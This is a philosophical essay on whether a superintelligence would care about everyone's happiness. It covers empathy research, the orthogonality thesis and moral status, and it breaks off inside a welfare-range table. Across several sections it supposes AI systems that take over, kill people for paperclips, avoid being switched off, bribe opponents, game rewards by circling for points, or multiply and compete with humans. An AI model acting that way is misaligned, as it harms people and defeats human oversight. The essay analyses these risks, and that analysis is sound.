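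Even if Pearce is right about everything, his argument gives no reason to trust the AI systems companies are building now, because his hopes rest on biologically enhanced humans, who might take centuries to arrive. He expected unfeeling machines to be poor at predicting people, and therefore easy to outwit, though he called his case for this indecisive. Language models running on ordinary hardware have since become good at talking about feelings, whether or not they have any. This makes it harder to believe that a machine must share people's feelings to influence them.

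A mind that cared about all sentient beings would not necessarily want to keep humans as they are. Pearce finds it unclear why such a mind would want "omnivorous killer apes" to exist in any form. It might rebuild each of us as "a blissful smart angel", or turn the available matter into blissful minds. He does not consider this harm, though many of the people it happened to probably would.

### People who feel what they see others feel

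Pearce models such a mind on people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone touch another person, and people with mirror-pain synaesthesia, who feel pain when they see someone hurt. About 1.6% of the students in one sample had the mirror-touch form. Pearce argues that nobody could wantonly hurt others while sharing their pain. He allows that human synaesthetes may still do harm because they have other cognitive limits, but if he is broadly right, they should be unusually empathic.

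The first evidence was encouraging. In *Mirror-touch synesthesia is linked with empathy*, Banissy and Ward (2007) tapped volunteers on the cheek while they watched a hand touch someone else's face, and asked them to report only the real taps. Synaesthetes often mistook the touch they felt from watching for a real tap. The ten synaesthetes also scored higher than 45 other people on an empathy questionnaire's measure of emotional reactions (17.2 against 13.6), but not significantly higher on its questions about understanding others or on the questionnaire as a whole.

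Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) tested a larger group in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*. Their 46 synaesthetes scored no higher on the same empathy questionnaire than 46 people without synaesthesia, and those who took tests of reading emotions from faces did no better. The synaesthetes scored lower on social skills. Of the 135 eligible volunteers who reported mirror touch, 30% also reported a diagnosis of autism, though the true figure is probably lower because the researchers recruited partly through an autism database. This overlap fits poorly with Pearce's use of "autistic" to describe intelligence that is blind to other minds.

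Baron-Cohen and his colleagues also showed synaesthetes videos in which someone touched a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker. The synaesthetes felt these touches too, only a little less strongly than touches to people (1.1 versus 1.5 on a scale up to 5). Since these objects have no feelings, a synaesthete's brain is, at least some of the time, producing a sensation of its own rather than registering what another being feels.

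The disagreement continues. Two further experiments, in *The relationship between mirror-touch synaesthesia and empathy* (2018), linked the condition to stronger emotional empathy and better reading of facial expressions, but found other kinds of empathy normal. Suggestion may also explain some of the reports. In *Trait phenomenological control predicts experience of mirror synaesthesia*, people who were easier to hypnotise more often reported feeling pain when they watched others in pain, although hypnotisability explained only about 7% of the variation in how often people reported it.

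### Do they help more?

The best evidence for Pearce comes from an experiment in which helping cost money. Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, showed women what appeared to be live video of another participant receiving electric shocks or slaps from a belt. The videos were actually recordings of an actor. On each trial a participant had six credits worth real money. Each credit she gave up weakened the next shock or slap by one point on a ten-point scale.

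Thirteen women who said they felt other people's pain in everyday life gave up an average of 3.32 credits per trial, compared with 1.94 for 18 women who did not. The first group also increased their donations more steeply as the victim's pain increased. They did not score higher on a questionnaire about general empathy, so the bodily feeling may explain the difference. In an earlier study, *Enhanced self-reported affect and prosocial behaviour without differential physiological responses*, Ioumpa, Graham and colleagues found that 18 synaesthetes gave more money to a stranger in an economic game than comparable women did.

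These groups are small, and Ioumpa and her colleagues could not tell whether the women in the pain experiment acted out of concern for the victim or to spare themselves. The difference matters for Pearce's argument because someone who only wants her own discomfort to stop may help, but she could also leave the room. The psychologist Daniel Batson, in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009), describes empathic concern as an emotion directed at the person in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. He reports strong experimental support for the view that it makes people want to help others for the others' sake.

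Some synaesthetes do seem to withdraw. In *Atypical emotion sharing in individuals with mirror sensory synaesthesia* (2024), 20 synaesthetes and 34 other people watched videos of people describing upsetting events, and rated how upset the speaker was and how upset they felt themselves. The synaesthetes' two ratings were much closer together, so they shared more of the distress they saw. But they judged the speaker's feelings no more accurately than the others did. When the researchers asked them to record a message to the speaker, they used fewer phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" than the others did.

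The researchers attribute this to these synaesthetes' trouble telling their own feelings from other people's. They compare it to medical care, where giving the right treatment requires knowing that the patient is the one in pain. In interviews for another study, some synaesthetes said they avoided people because the feelings became too intense. A mind that felt the pain of every animal on Earth would have a much stronger reason to look away.

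### Does representing a pain require having it?

A man who once had kidney stones can remember what the pain was like without feeling it again. He has kept much of the knowledge but very little of the urge to make the pain stop. Pearce could reply that memories are poor copies, and that a perfect copy would hurt as much as the original. But a superintelligence could feel each kind of pain once, record how bad it was, and consult that record from then on instead of repeatedly running perfect copies.

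A superintelligence might not need to share our feelings to understand us. The blog Qualia Computing republished part of Pearce's chapter as *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, and a reader, G Gordon Worley III, objected that the argument assumes other minds work like ours. Humans understand one another partly by using the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. A superintelligence could model us in some other way, and Worley saw no reason why empathy would then follow.

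Accurate understanding can also serve cruelty. A sadist has to know that his victim is suffering, and the better he understands her, the more effectively he can hurt her. Pearce would say that the sadist doesn't really understand his victim, because he doesn't feel the blows. Most sadists would probably stop if they felt their victims' pain. But people put up with their own pain when they want something enough, as marathon runners do. A superintelligence that felt our pain as its own might likewise put up with it in order to make paperclips, so the harm it did us would not be wanton.

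Understanding everyone includes understanding people who enjoy conquest or despise their neighbours. Pearce expects that if ordinary humans could read one another's minds, most relationships would "collapse in acrimony", because so many of our thoughts are unkind. A full-spectrum superintelligence would share Genghis Khan's delight as well as his victims' terror, and would need some way to weigh them. Pearce answers that pleasure and pain themselves show what is important, and he defines intelligence partly as the ability to tell what is important. He admits that what matters is "hugely contentious". So a mind that meets his definition already accepts much of what he wants to prove about happiness.

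The blog's author concedes in a reply to Worley that the most powerful minds need not be intelligent in Pearce's sense. He writes that an AI without feelings could "take over the world" and would lack only the ability to explore and understand experience. An army that wanted a machine to win wars would have little reason to add that ability, especially if it made the machine reluctant to fight.

### Empathy for one and empathy for all

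Even genuine concern can make people less fair. In one of two experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995), participants could move a child called Sheri Summers into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children who needed it more. Participants whom the experimenters had led to feel empathy for Sheri were significantly more likely to move her.

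In the other experiment, participants assigned tasks to workers, and empathy again led some of them to favour one person. Those participants agreed with everyone else that favouritism was less fair and less moral, but they cared more about helping the person they felt for.

Pearce has a good reply. Sheri benefited because participants felt for her and not for the other children. A mind that felt every child's distress equally vividly would have no favourite, and the children in greatest need would move it most. But Pearce warns that raising oxytocin, a hormone that promotes trust, could make people less friendly to outsiders by strengthening bonds within their group. He therefore wants to combine empathy with systematic reasoning. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) also presents the two as working together.

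Empathy for everyone at once would remove empathy's bias toward particular individuals, but a mind needs a reason to spread its attention so evenly. A mind that already wanted to be fair would try to find out how everyone felt. One that only wanted to get things done might study the beings that could help or hinder it and ignore hens in battery cages, which it could understand if it tried, because its goals gave it no reason to study them.

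### Are separate selves an illusion?

A mind that felt everyone's pain might still distinguish its own pain from the pain it was copying, and care only about its own. The blog tries to answer this objection by rejecting "Closed Individualism", roughly the view that each of us is a separate subject who lasts from birth to death. It argues that a full-spectrum superintelligence would recognize that this view is false and, if rational, would therefore aim for the wellbeing of all sentient beings.

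If he is right, Sidgwick's conflict between prudence and benevolence disappears, because self-interest and concern for everyone would recommend the same act. The soldier who runs from the grenade wants to save himself, but if his five comrades are him too, running protects only one of his six lives.

If a single subject has every experience, as one version of the idea holds, it is hard to explain why I can't feel your toothache. A supporter can say that the one subject feels your toothache and mine in two places that have no access to each other, but that sounds like two subjects. Pearce's own theory doesn't help, since he argues that 1.3 billion Chinese minds could never be a single subject of experience, however closely connected, and he requires a superintelligence to have a self.

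Crisp raised a more modest version against egoism, that perhaps only memories and habits connect a person to his future self. But the egoist could respond by caring less about his own future rather than more about everyone else's. He also need not have the delusion Pearce describes, since Sidgwick's egoist never claimed that the world centres on him.

Giving up the belief in separate selves could also be dangerous for individuals. Most people will accept an hour in the dentist's chair to avoid years of toothache, because they will enjoy those years themselves. A superintelligence that thought all lives belonged to one subject could use the same reasoning to accept one hen's lifetime of misery if it made a million other hens happy, even though the first hen would enjoy none of that happiness.

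## Could a superintelligence know what is good and pursue something else?

A machine that felt nothing for anyone could still read every book on ethics and give better moral advice than any philosopher. According to the orthogonality thesis, it might never want to follow that advice. Bostrom (2012) named the thesis and argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will*.

He used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is useful whatever the end is. A charity trying to deliver vaccines and a machine trying to make as many paperclips as possible both have to find suppliers and foresee delays. A machine that planned well enough might turn everything within reach, including us, into paperclips without making any mistake about how to get more of them.

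Bostrom thought people misjudge machines because they compare them with humans, who are all very similar. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem to have had little in common. Intelligent aliens would probably want food and safety, since they too would have evolved. A machine need not care about either. Its only goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human-like values.

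In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A mind that wanted above all to be stupid would not stay clever for long, and one that needed twenty years to check what its goal was could hardly pursue it. But wanting paperclips raises no such problem. Suppose a powerful being threatened to destroy humanity unless people designed an efficient paperclip-making AI within a million years. Anyone who thinks no such AI can exist has to say that people would fail, however much they learned.

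### Possible, easy or likely

People who discuss the thesis often confuse three claims: that a superintelligence with bad goals is possible, that it would be as easy to build as one with good goals, and that the superintelligences people actually build will probably have bad goals. The first two can be true even if the third is false. For example, cars without brakes are possible, and easier to build than cars with brakes, but hardly anyone sells them.

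Bostrom's argument is about what is possible, and he noted that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one chooses. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. Armstrong considers the thesis mainly a warning to designers, who will want a system with goals from a narrow range and must work carefully to get one.

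If the convergence claim means that high intelligence guarantees concern for everyone, it implies that a superintelligence with bad goals is impossible. A weaker version could allow rare exceptions, but high intelligence would still have to make bad goals harder to have. Showing that bad superintelligences are unlikely would not establish either version, because careful engineers could make them rare even if intelligence did nothing to help.

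### Why would a mind keep a bad goal?

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines a paperclip-making AI that considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares them by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal nearly always leads to more.

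People reason the same way about what they care about most. If someone offered a mother a pill that would make her stop loving her children and feel perfectly content about it, she would refuse, because she would judge the offer by what she loves now rather than by how content she would be afterwards.

Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity and lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal so that others would trust it enough to trade, or it might already have the goal of becoming more compassionate. Häggström adds a case of blackmail, in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures the paperclip maker. The stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker agrees because that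 way there will be more paperclips. This change happens to be good for forests, but an AI that hated forests could make the same kind of threat.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever machine could not look beyond paperclips and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did this never had paperclips as its final goal, and that its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a final goal that no moral discovery would change, which is part of what he was trying to show.

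Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but once the agent has dropped the goal, it no longer has any reason to take the means to it, so it never fails to pursue a goal it has. If they are right, a superintelligence's goals might change without any lapse in rationality. That gives some hope that a bad goal would not last, but no reason to expect a good one to replace it.

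### The argument that a superintelligence must be moral

Goal preservation would not matter if moral knowledge could move a mind directly. The argument that it would has three premises.

1. Moral realism is true, so there are moral facts to discover.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can find out which moral claims are true.
3. Moral internalism is true, so judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it.

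If all three hold, a superintelligence would know what is right and want to do it. Häggström calls a similar set of claims the "Moral Realism Tall Order", though in his version moral knowledge compels the mind to act rather than just giving it some motivation. He doubts that the claims are all true, but agrees that if they were, the paperclip maker would probably give up its goal.

Experts take these premises seriously. Leonard Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, 65.4% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 25.9% towards anti-realism. Internalism was favoured by 41.2%, and 44.8% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right without being at all motivated to do it. The survey had no question on whether moral truths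 are knowable, but few philosophers now deny that they are. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and if the same people answered both questions, somewhere between about 7% and 41% of them hold both views. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which suggests that the true share is not near the top of that range.

The motivation that comes with a moral judgment may also be too weak to determine what someone does. A man can sincerely judge that he ought to give his bonus to charity, feel some desire to do it, and still buy a motorbike instead. Bostrom made the same point about machines, which might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation from their moral beliefs. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

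### Dung's reply

Dung accepts the strongest form of internalism for the sake of argument and still thinks a superintelligence could be bad. He asks what internalists say about an amoralist, someone who understands moral theory very well but does not care about it. An amoralist might be a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice but feels no urge to follow it. Some psychopaths may be like this.

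Internalists usually accept that such a professor could exist, but deny that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. They say that when she calls cruelty wrong, she doesn't really mean it, and is perhaps only reporting what other people call wrong. So internalism restricts what we may call a moral judgement, but not what kinds of mind can exist.

Dung then imagines a superintelligence that says killing is wrong but keeps turning people into paperclips. Internalism implies that it is not making a sincere moral judgement, but it still kills people, and Dung writes that this "is not comforting."

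A defender of the argument could answer that such a machine does not really know the moral truth and is therefore less than superintelligent. But the professor's reasoning is not at fault. A machine like her could predict every moral verdict a good person would give and be no worse at chemistry or military strategy. Bostrom grants that there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but he also allows that a mind could lack the faculty needed for full understanding and still be excellent at getting what it wants.

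Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, someone would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals in order to have or learn certain abilities. I think he is right that internalism can't show this, because it is a claim about how minds work, which no definition of moral judgement can establish.

Even if the argument succeeded, humans might not survive. As Häggström points out, if pleasure is the only good, a superintelligence might have strong moral reasons to replace us with something that produces more of it. Bostrom once suggested a compromise that would leave us the Milky Way and use almost everything else to produce pleasure.

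### Yudkowsky's change of mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky now warns that superintelligence would kill everyone, but in the 1990s he expected it to be moral. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he reconstructs an argument he made in 1997 for building one. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it, so they should build a superintelligence to find it for them. He took any warning that the machine would wipe out humanity to mean either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was.

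This leaves out the possibility that there is a right thing to do and the machine does something else. Yudkowsky says he missed it because he thought of "should" as a force that would compel any mind that worked out what it should do. He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever could compel every possible mind was what people mean by "right".

He gave up this view gradually. By 2001 he was recommending that designers make AI friendly as a precaution, but he was still unsure whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he says he finally abandoned the view while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces certain outcomes without thinking. He noticed that the device, human intelligence and natural selection all push the future into a narrow range of outcomes. An AI would do this by predicting the results of its possible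 actions and ranking them. If someone changed the ranking, the same machinery would steer towards a different future. He concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity and filled space with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

His change of mind exposes a mistake in one argument for convergence, but it does not prove the orthogonality thesis. A reader called Roko objected that not every mind works by ranking outcomes, and that there was no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to start working that way. If a superintelligence had no fixed ranking, it might be more open to changing its goals.

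### Intelligence that can question its goals

Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that people who fear superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. When they say that a machine could escape human control, they mean general intelligence like ours, only greater. When they say that it could have any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon think that each claim is true in its own sense of the word, but that the two cannot be combined to argue that superintelligence threatens our survival.

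Müller and Cannon say that general intelligence includes the ability to step back from a task. An adult who plays chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win. They then imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. People who fear such a machine expect it to realise that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

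Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. A superintelligence can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing this. It can also consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means winning fewer games, the claim may be false. If "bad" means causing more suffering, the machine may agree that it would be bad and still not see why it should care. To show that it would care, Müller and Cannon would need something like the argument from realism and internalism.

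This reply seems right for a machine with one clear goal. But Müller and Cannon point out that humans revise their goals, and that someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to want something else. Häggström attributes this flexibility to people not knowing exactly what their final goals are. But a machine might not know its final goals either, especially if nobody had written them down.

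Müller and Cannon do not conclude that advanced AI is safe. They accept that a merely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and think a superintelligence might come to agree.

### Could a mind be brilliant and care about nothing sensible?

A writer on an internet forum who is about 85% confident in moral realism puts the chance that the orthogonality thesis is true near 50%. The writer's argument against the thesis uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays but otherwise cares about pain in the usual way. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday, although he knows he will suffer terribly when Tuesday comes. The writer thinks that if the man were fully rational, he would see that the day makes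 no difference. The writer expects a superintelligence to see likewise that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, just as it would master calculus.

The writer also thinks that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip maker proves little, since we can imagine a brilliant creationist too and still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution. This is a fair objection to anyone who relies on imagination alone. But fossils are evidence against the creationist's belief, whereas the paperclip maker need not have any false beliefs. Neither does Parfit's man, who knows exactly how much Tuesday will hurt. Bostrom is willing to grant that the man is irrational, but denies that he must be unintelligent, because he may be excellent at planning.

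A commenter on the post compared possible beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. Reasoning moves a mind towards a centre by making its views more coherent, but the centre it reaches depends on where it starts. The post's writer disagreed, arguing that reasoning can also reveal new truths. The 50% estimate therefore depends heavily on whether reason can discover what is worth wanting, as well as make existing views consistent.

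### Goals that a machine has to learn

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks coherence might be enough. He first argues that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program directly. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to hold paper or if nobody is left to use it. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out for itself what its goal was.

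Learning a final goal is puzzling because learning requires a standard of success, and any standard for judging a final goal seems to be the real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, the degree to which all of a mind's beliefs and aims fit together. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, he improves his goals without consulting a deeper goal he had all along.

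A mind also has to be coherent over time, which means cooperating with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a version of Parfit's man, a woman called Hortense, who books an operation for next Tuesday without proper anaesthetic to save a little money. Hortense knows that she will try to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to hire thugs to drag her there. Street describes her as at war with herself.

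Petersen then extends this cooperation to the machine's descendants. Software can copy and alter itself, so the machine would find no sharp line between them and its future selves. It would want its descendants to carry on its goals, and would see that its human designers had wanted the same of it. To learn what its goal was, it would therefore have to ask why they wanted paperclips, and would discover that they wanted useful ones. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on an office-supply shop, the machine would notice that other people had shaped her goals too. Eventually it would be trying to make everyone's goals fit together, which Petersen thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

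The first half of this argument is better than the second. A machine that has to interpret its instructions has good reason to study the people who wrote them. But once it understands what they wanted, it need not want the same. People can learn that their great-grandparents hoped the family would keep the farm, and still sell it. The lack of a sharp line between two minds also doesn't show that both deserve equal weight. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who wanted as much suffering as possible could be perfectly coherent.

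Petersen also admits that his argument would fail for a goal simple enough to write down, such as making as many paperclips as possible of a precisely specified alloy, shape and size. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, which is much higher than most defenders of the orthogonality thesis would give.

### Does learning about the world bring moral learning with it?

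The philosopher Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, asks whether machines could reliably notice what matters ethically in a situation and respond appropriately. He suspects that this ability has the same root as the ability to learn about the world. If so, he writes, it might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence" (quoted in Dung). Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits as well as moral ones.

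His abstract for *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* suggests how the two abilities might be connected. An animal looking for food builds a model of its surroundings that includes expectations about both what things will be like and how good or bad they will be. Evaluation is therefore part of ordinary learning from the start. But a fox that learns where the rabbits are has learned what is good for foxes, and it would need some further reason to care what is good for rabbits.

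Language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, give Railton's view some support. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that they consistently show strong moral understanding, and are therefore much less likely to exploit a badly worded request. So we can't assume that a superintelligence would misunderstand morality or take every order literally.

Dung replies that moral understanding is an ability, whereas the orthogonality thesis is about goals. He points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to earn as much reward as possible and its designers decide what earns reward. They can train a powerful system to pursue almost anything, including points in a video game. Some systems have become skilled at something pointless, going round in circles to collect points for ever instead of playing the game as intended.

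This does not fully answer Railton, whose claim is about responding appropriately as well as understanding. Dung admits it is an open question whether designers could train a system to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks by rewarding it for just anything. If only some kinds of reward produce such broad ability, high intelligence would limit which goals a system could have. A capable mind might have to care about accuracy or cooperation, but that would be very different from wanting everyone to be happy, including every hen.

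### A mind without one rigid goal

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), the systems theorist Francis Heylighen rejected the idea of a superintelligence that derives all its actions from one rigid goal. He thinks such a machine could not act intelligently, because it would have too many possibilities to consider. A chess player with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns would face some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, more than there are particles in the universe. The real world has even more possibilities than chess, so a mind needs some way to ignore nearly all of them.

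Heylighen argues that values guide choices. An animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating its chances of survival, because it has evolved a sense of taste that usually makes it reject poison. People have a huge number of such reactions, which often conflict and keep one another in check. Language models have absorbed human values along with human knowledge, and both affect what they write next. Heylighen thinks there is no chance that a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would suggest using human flesh.

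This is a serious objection to treating the paperclip maker as a forecast, since today's models are not built like that, but it does less to show that such a machine is impossible. Chess programs also face far too many possible games to examine, yet they beat every human while pursuing only victory, because they have learned which moves deserve attention. Heylighen would answer that shortcuts for chess do not work in the open world. But a burglar's sense of which windows matter does work there, and it does not make him care about the people who live in the house.

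Heylighen also expects the texts that models learn from to be largely decent, because authors want readers to approve of what they propose. But libraries also contain many war plans and crime novels. And if models get their values from these texts, training on different texts could have produced an equally capable model with worse values. A model trained only on the writings of slaveholders might be excellent at engineering and treat slavery as acceptable. So knowledge and values could be inseparable within each mind, as Heylighen believes, and still differ greatly from one mind to another.

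He thinks AI could become harmful if agents could copy themselves with variations. The ones that spread best would multiply, whether or not they were useful to anyone. They might then develop values that conflicted with ours and compete with people for electricity.

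## Whose happiness would count, and how much?

A superintelligence that wanted everyone to be happy would have to decide who counts as everyone. Suppose it advises a farmer on whether to spray a wheat field. It might consider only the farmer and the people who eat the bread, or it might also consider the mice and insects in the field, and even the software that steers the tractor. It would need some idea of what happiness is for each of them and some way to compare a mouse's happiness with the farmer's. Two superintelligences that both wanted happiness for everyone could answer these questions differently and give the farmer opposite advice.

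### Who is included?

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham pointed out that a full-grown horse is more rational than a newborn baby. So anyone who protects the baby but not the horse must have a reason other than the baby's ability to think. Bentham thought the criterion should be whether a being can suffer. By this criterion, pigs count, and so do any insects and digital minds that can suffer.

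In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer quotes Thomas Jefferson's remark that Isaac Newton's superior understanding did not make him lord of other people's property or persons. Singer argues that if greater intelligence does not entitle one human to use another, it does not entitle humans to use animals either. The same argument would protect humans from a superintelligence if the superintelligence accepted it. Equal consideration need not mean equal treatment, since someone who gives equal weight to equal interests can still save a person before a bird because the person has plans and usually loses more by dying.

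Immanuel Kant thought that the ability to set its own ends by reasoning gives a being dignity. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that he thought people may treat beings without this ability as mere means. He opposed cruelty to animals, but only because it might make people cruel to one another. By his criterion, a hen does not count, but a superintelligence might, even if it felt nothing.

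Newborn babies can't set ends by reasoning either. One reply is that they have the potential to, but a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army, and some people with severe cognitive impairments lack even the potential. It is also hard to say why better reasoning would not bring higher status, which would give clever people a stronger right to life than other people, and a superintelligence a stronger right than any human. Kant's defenders can avoid this by treating the ability as a threshold, so that everyone who reaches it has the same status.

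If being human is enough for full moral status, all humans have it, whatever their abilities. But if there were intelligent Martians, some of them born with severe impairments, it would seem arbitrary to protect impaired humans and not impaired Martians. Some philosophers therefore extend full moral status to every member of any species whose typical members reason well. Jeff McMahan tests this idea by imagining that scientists enhance chimpanzees until the "Superchimps" outnumber the ordinary ones. The typical chimp would then reason well, so an ordinary chimp would gain full moral status although nothing about him had changed.

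Another view is that we owe special protection to members of our own community, much as parents owe it to their children. But this duty gives reasons only to people inside the community. On this view, a Martian with no ties to humanity would have no reason to spare a human baby, and a superintelligence might be in the same position.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that a machine could be a person without feeling anything. They start from the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens are free and equal because they have the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them out of real commitment, and the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes their own lives go well. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think neither ability requires feelings. They argue that people are really committed to fairness if they keep to fair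 terms even when cheating would benefit them. Researchers could test a machine for this commitment by simulating votes in which it is sometimes in the majority and sometimes in the minority.

They do not think today's systems have these abilities, or that future systems will acquire them spontaneously. Someone would probably have to build them in deliberately. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar tentatively favour accepting such machines as persons but rethinking what persons would owe one another, since a machine's identity and conditions for survival could be very different from a human's.

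The table shows whom each criterion would include.

| What makes a being count | People of every race | Pigs | Bees | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience | Yes | Yes | If they feel anything | If they feel anything |
| Rational agency | Yes, but babies are a problem | No | No | If they can set their own ends by reasoning |
| Human species | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shared community | Yes, if the community is humanity | Perhaps as pets | No | If they belong to the community |
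| Goals of one's own, with or without feelings | Yes | Probably | Perhaps | If the goals are really theirs |

### Why these criteria do not exclude a race

Someone who wants to exclude a race needs a criterion that his own race meets and the other race does not. But people of every race feel pain, reason and belong to the human species. If he demands unusual intelligence, he has to test individuals, and he would then exclude many of his own relatives and admit many of the people he wanted to keep out.

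Slaveholders lived beside the people they enslaved and depended on their work, so those people belonged to their community by any ordinary test. A slaveholder therefore couldn't exclude them by saying that he owed concern only to his own community. Even when two groups live far apart, loyalty explains why people help their own group first, but it doesn't show that a stranger's pain counts for nothing.

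He could still insist that moral status depends on ancestry itself. But he would then have to accept that he would count for nothing if he turned out to have the wrong ancestry, and explain why people with different ancestors should accept his choice of ancestry over their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people have routinely denied the moral status of foreigners and racial minorities, but that hardly anyone now openly defends doing so on principle.

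Singer thinks favouring one's own species is wrong for the same reason racism is. But some philosophers defend giving weight to species membership, partly because it protects people whose mental abilities are no greater than a dog's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* discusses views that base the moral status of all human beings on their species or their humanity, rather than on their individual abilities. These views may draw the line arbitrarily, but unlike racism, they are meant to include every human.

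A superintelligence would probably have no false beliefs about what people of another race can feel or understand, so such beliefs would not make it racist. It could still favour one race if its makers had given it that goal.

### What would their happiness consist in?

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar mention an artist who is devoted to her work and does not care whether she is happy. Suppose a superintelligence can do one of three things for her. It can give her a drug that would keep her cheerful for life but make her lose interest in painting, give her a studio where she would complete the pictures she wants to finish but be miserable, or persuade her to spend her time studying and seeing friends, which she neither wants nor enjoys.

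If welfare is pleasure, as hedonism holds, she should get the drug. If it is getting what one wants, she should get the studio. An adviser who considered knowledge and friendship good in themselves, and ranked them above artistic achievement, would direct her to her books and friends.

After taking the drug, she would no longer want to paint, and she might have everything she still wanted. Someone who thinks welfare consists of getting what one wants therefore has to say whether her wishes before or after the drug count. The adviser who values knowledge and friendship for their own sake needs a full list of such goods and a way to rank them, and might keep her in a life she disliked.

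The three views often give the same answer about humans, who usually feel something when they get what they want, but they differ more about machines. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "experientialist" for theories on which welfare consists of good and bad experiences. On these theories, nothing can be good or bad for a machine without experiences, though on the others such a machine might do well by achieving its goals or gaining knowledge. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), some respondents thought that welfare requires something like real goals or desires, rather than subjective experience.

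Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, think such a machine might have interests if it remembered its past as its own and had commitments that guided what it did. A goal its designer gave it might not be its own, so they suggest testing whether the machine keeps a commitment when nobody is telling it to and when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, and whether it revises the commitment for good reasons. They acknowledge that other philosophers think only a sentient being can have welfare. They also treat each running copy of such a self as a separate candidate for concern, so a company that ran a million copies might add a million beings to "everyone".

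### How do you compare a hen with a human?

Suppose two planners agree that only pleasure and pain matter, and that every being that feels them counts. They still need to know whether a hen's worst hour is as bad as a person's. A being's welfare range is the difference between the best and the worst welfare it can have. If a human's range is 1 and a hen's is 0.5, then the hen's best and worst experiences are about half as intense as the human's.

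Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* tries to quantify this for 11 farmed species. These are seven of its estimates, with the human range set at 1.

| Species | Middle estimate (50th percentile) | Low to high (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
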